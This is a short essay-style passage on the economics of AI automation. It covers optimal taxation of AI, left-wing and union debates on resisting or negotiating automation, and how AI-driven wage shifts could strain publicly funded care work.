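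Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model when governments should subsidise AI and when they should tax it. While manual workers earn less than desk workers, the best policy in their model is to subsidise AI, because this narrows the pay gap. Once desk workers start wanting manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise manual work. A basic income doesn't change this conclusion. But the model assumes that an hour of manual work is no more unpleasant than an hour at a desk. If people dislike manual work more, manual pay would have to rise further before desk workers wanted to switch, so the change from subsidising AI to taxing it would come later.

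Unions and the left disagree about whether to resist automation or steer it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, in *Inventing the Future* (2015), wanted the left to demand full automation along with a basic income and a shorter working week. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) defends workers who resist machines, arguing that employers use machines to gain control. Martin Ford's "AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs", in the left-wing American magazine *In These Times*, predicts that AI will make a new social contract inevitable. Even if that is right, the new contract may not be better for workers.

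In practice, unions both resist automation and negotiate terms for accepting it. The dockworkers kept a ban on full automation, while Hollywood's writers, after their 2023 strike, accepted AI under rules about credit and pay. Resisting makes more sense for workers who have no other income and whose jobs pay well above the alternatives. If a job is dangerous and badly paid, and the workers have something else to live on, keeping the machine out mainly preserves the danger. A union also answers to its current members, who may reasonably prefer a bad job to a promise of future support.

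Care workers are unusual because governments pay for so much of their work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which private firms and public services have to pay the same wage to attract workers. If AI raised private wages, public care would cost more, and a government that mainly taxed wages might struggle to pay for it as more income went to owners of capital. Carers' pay would then depend partly on whether governments were willing to tax those owners.
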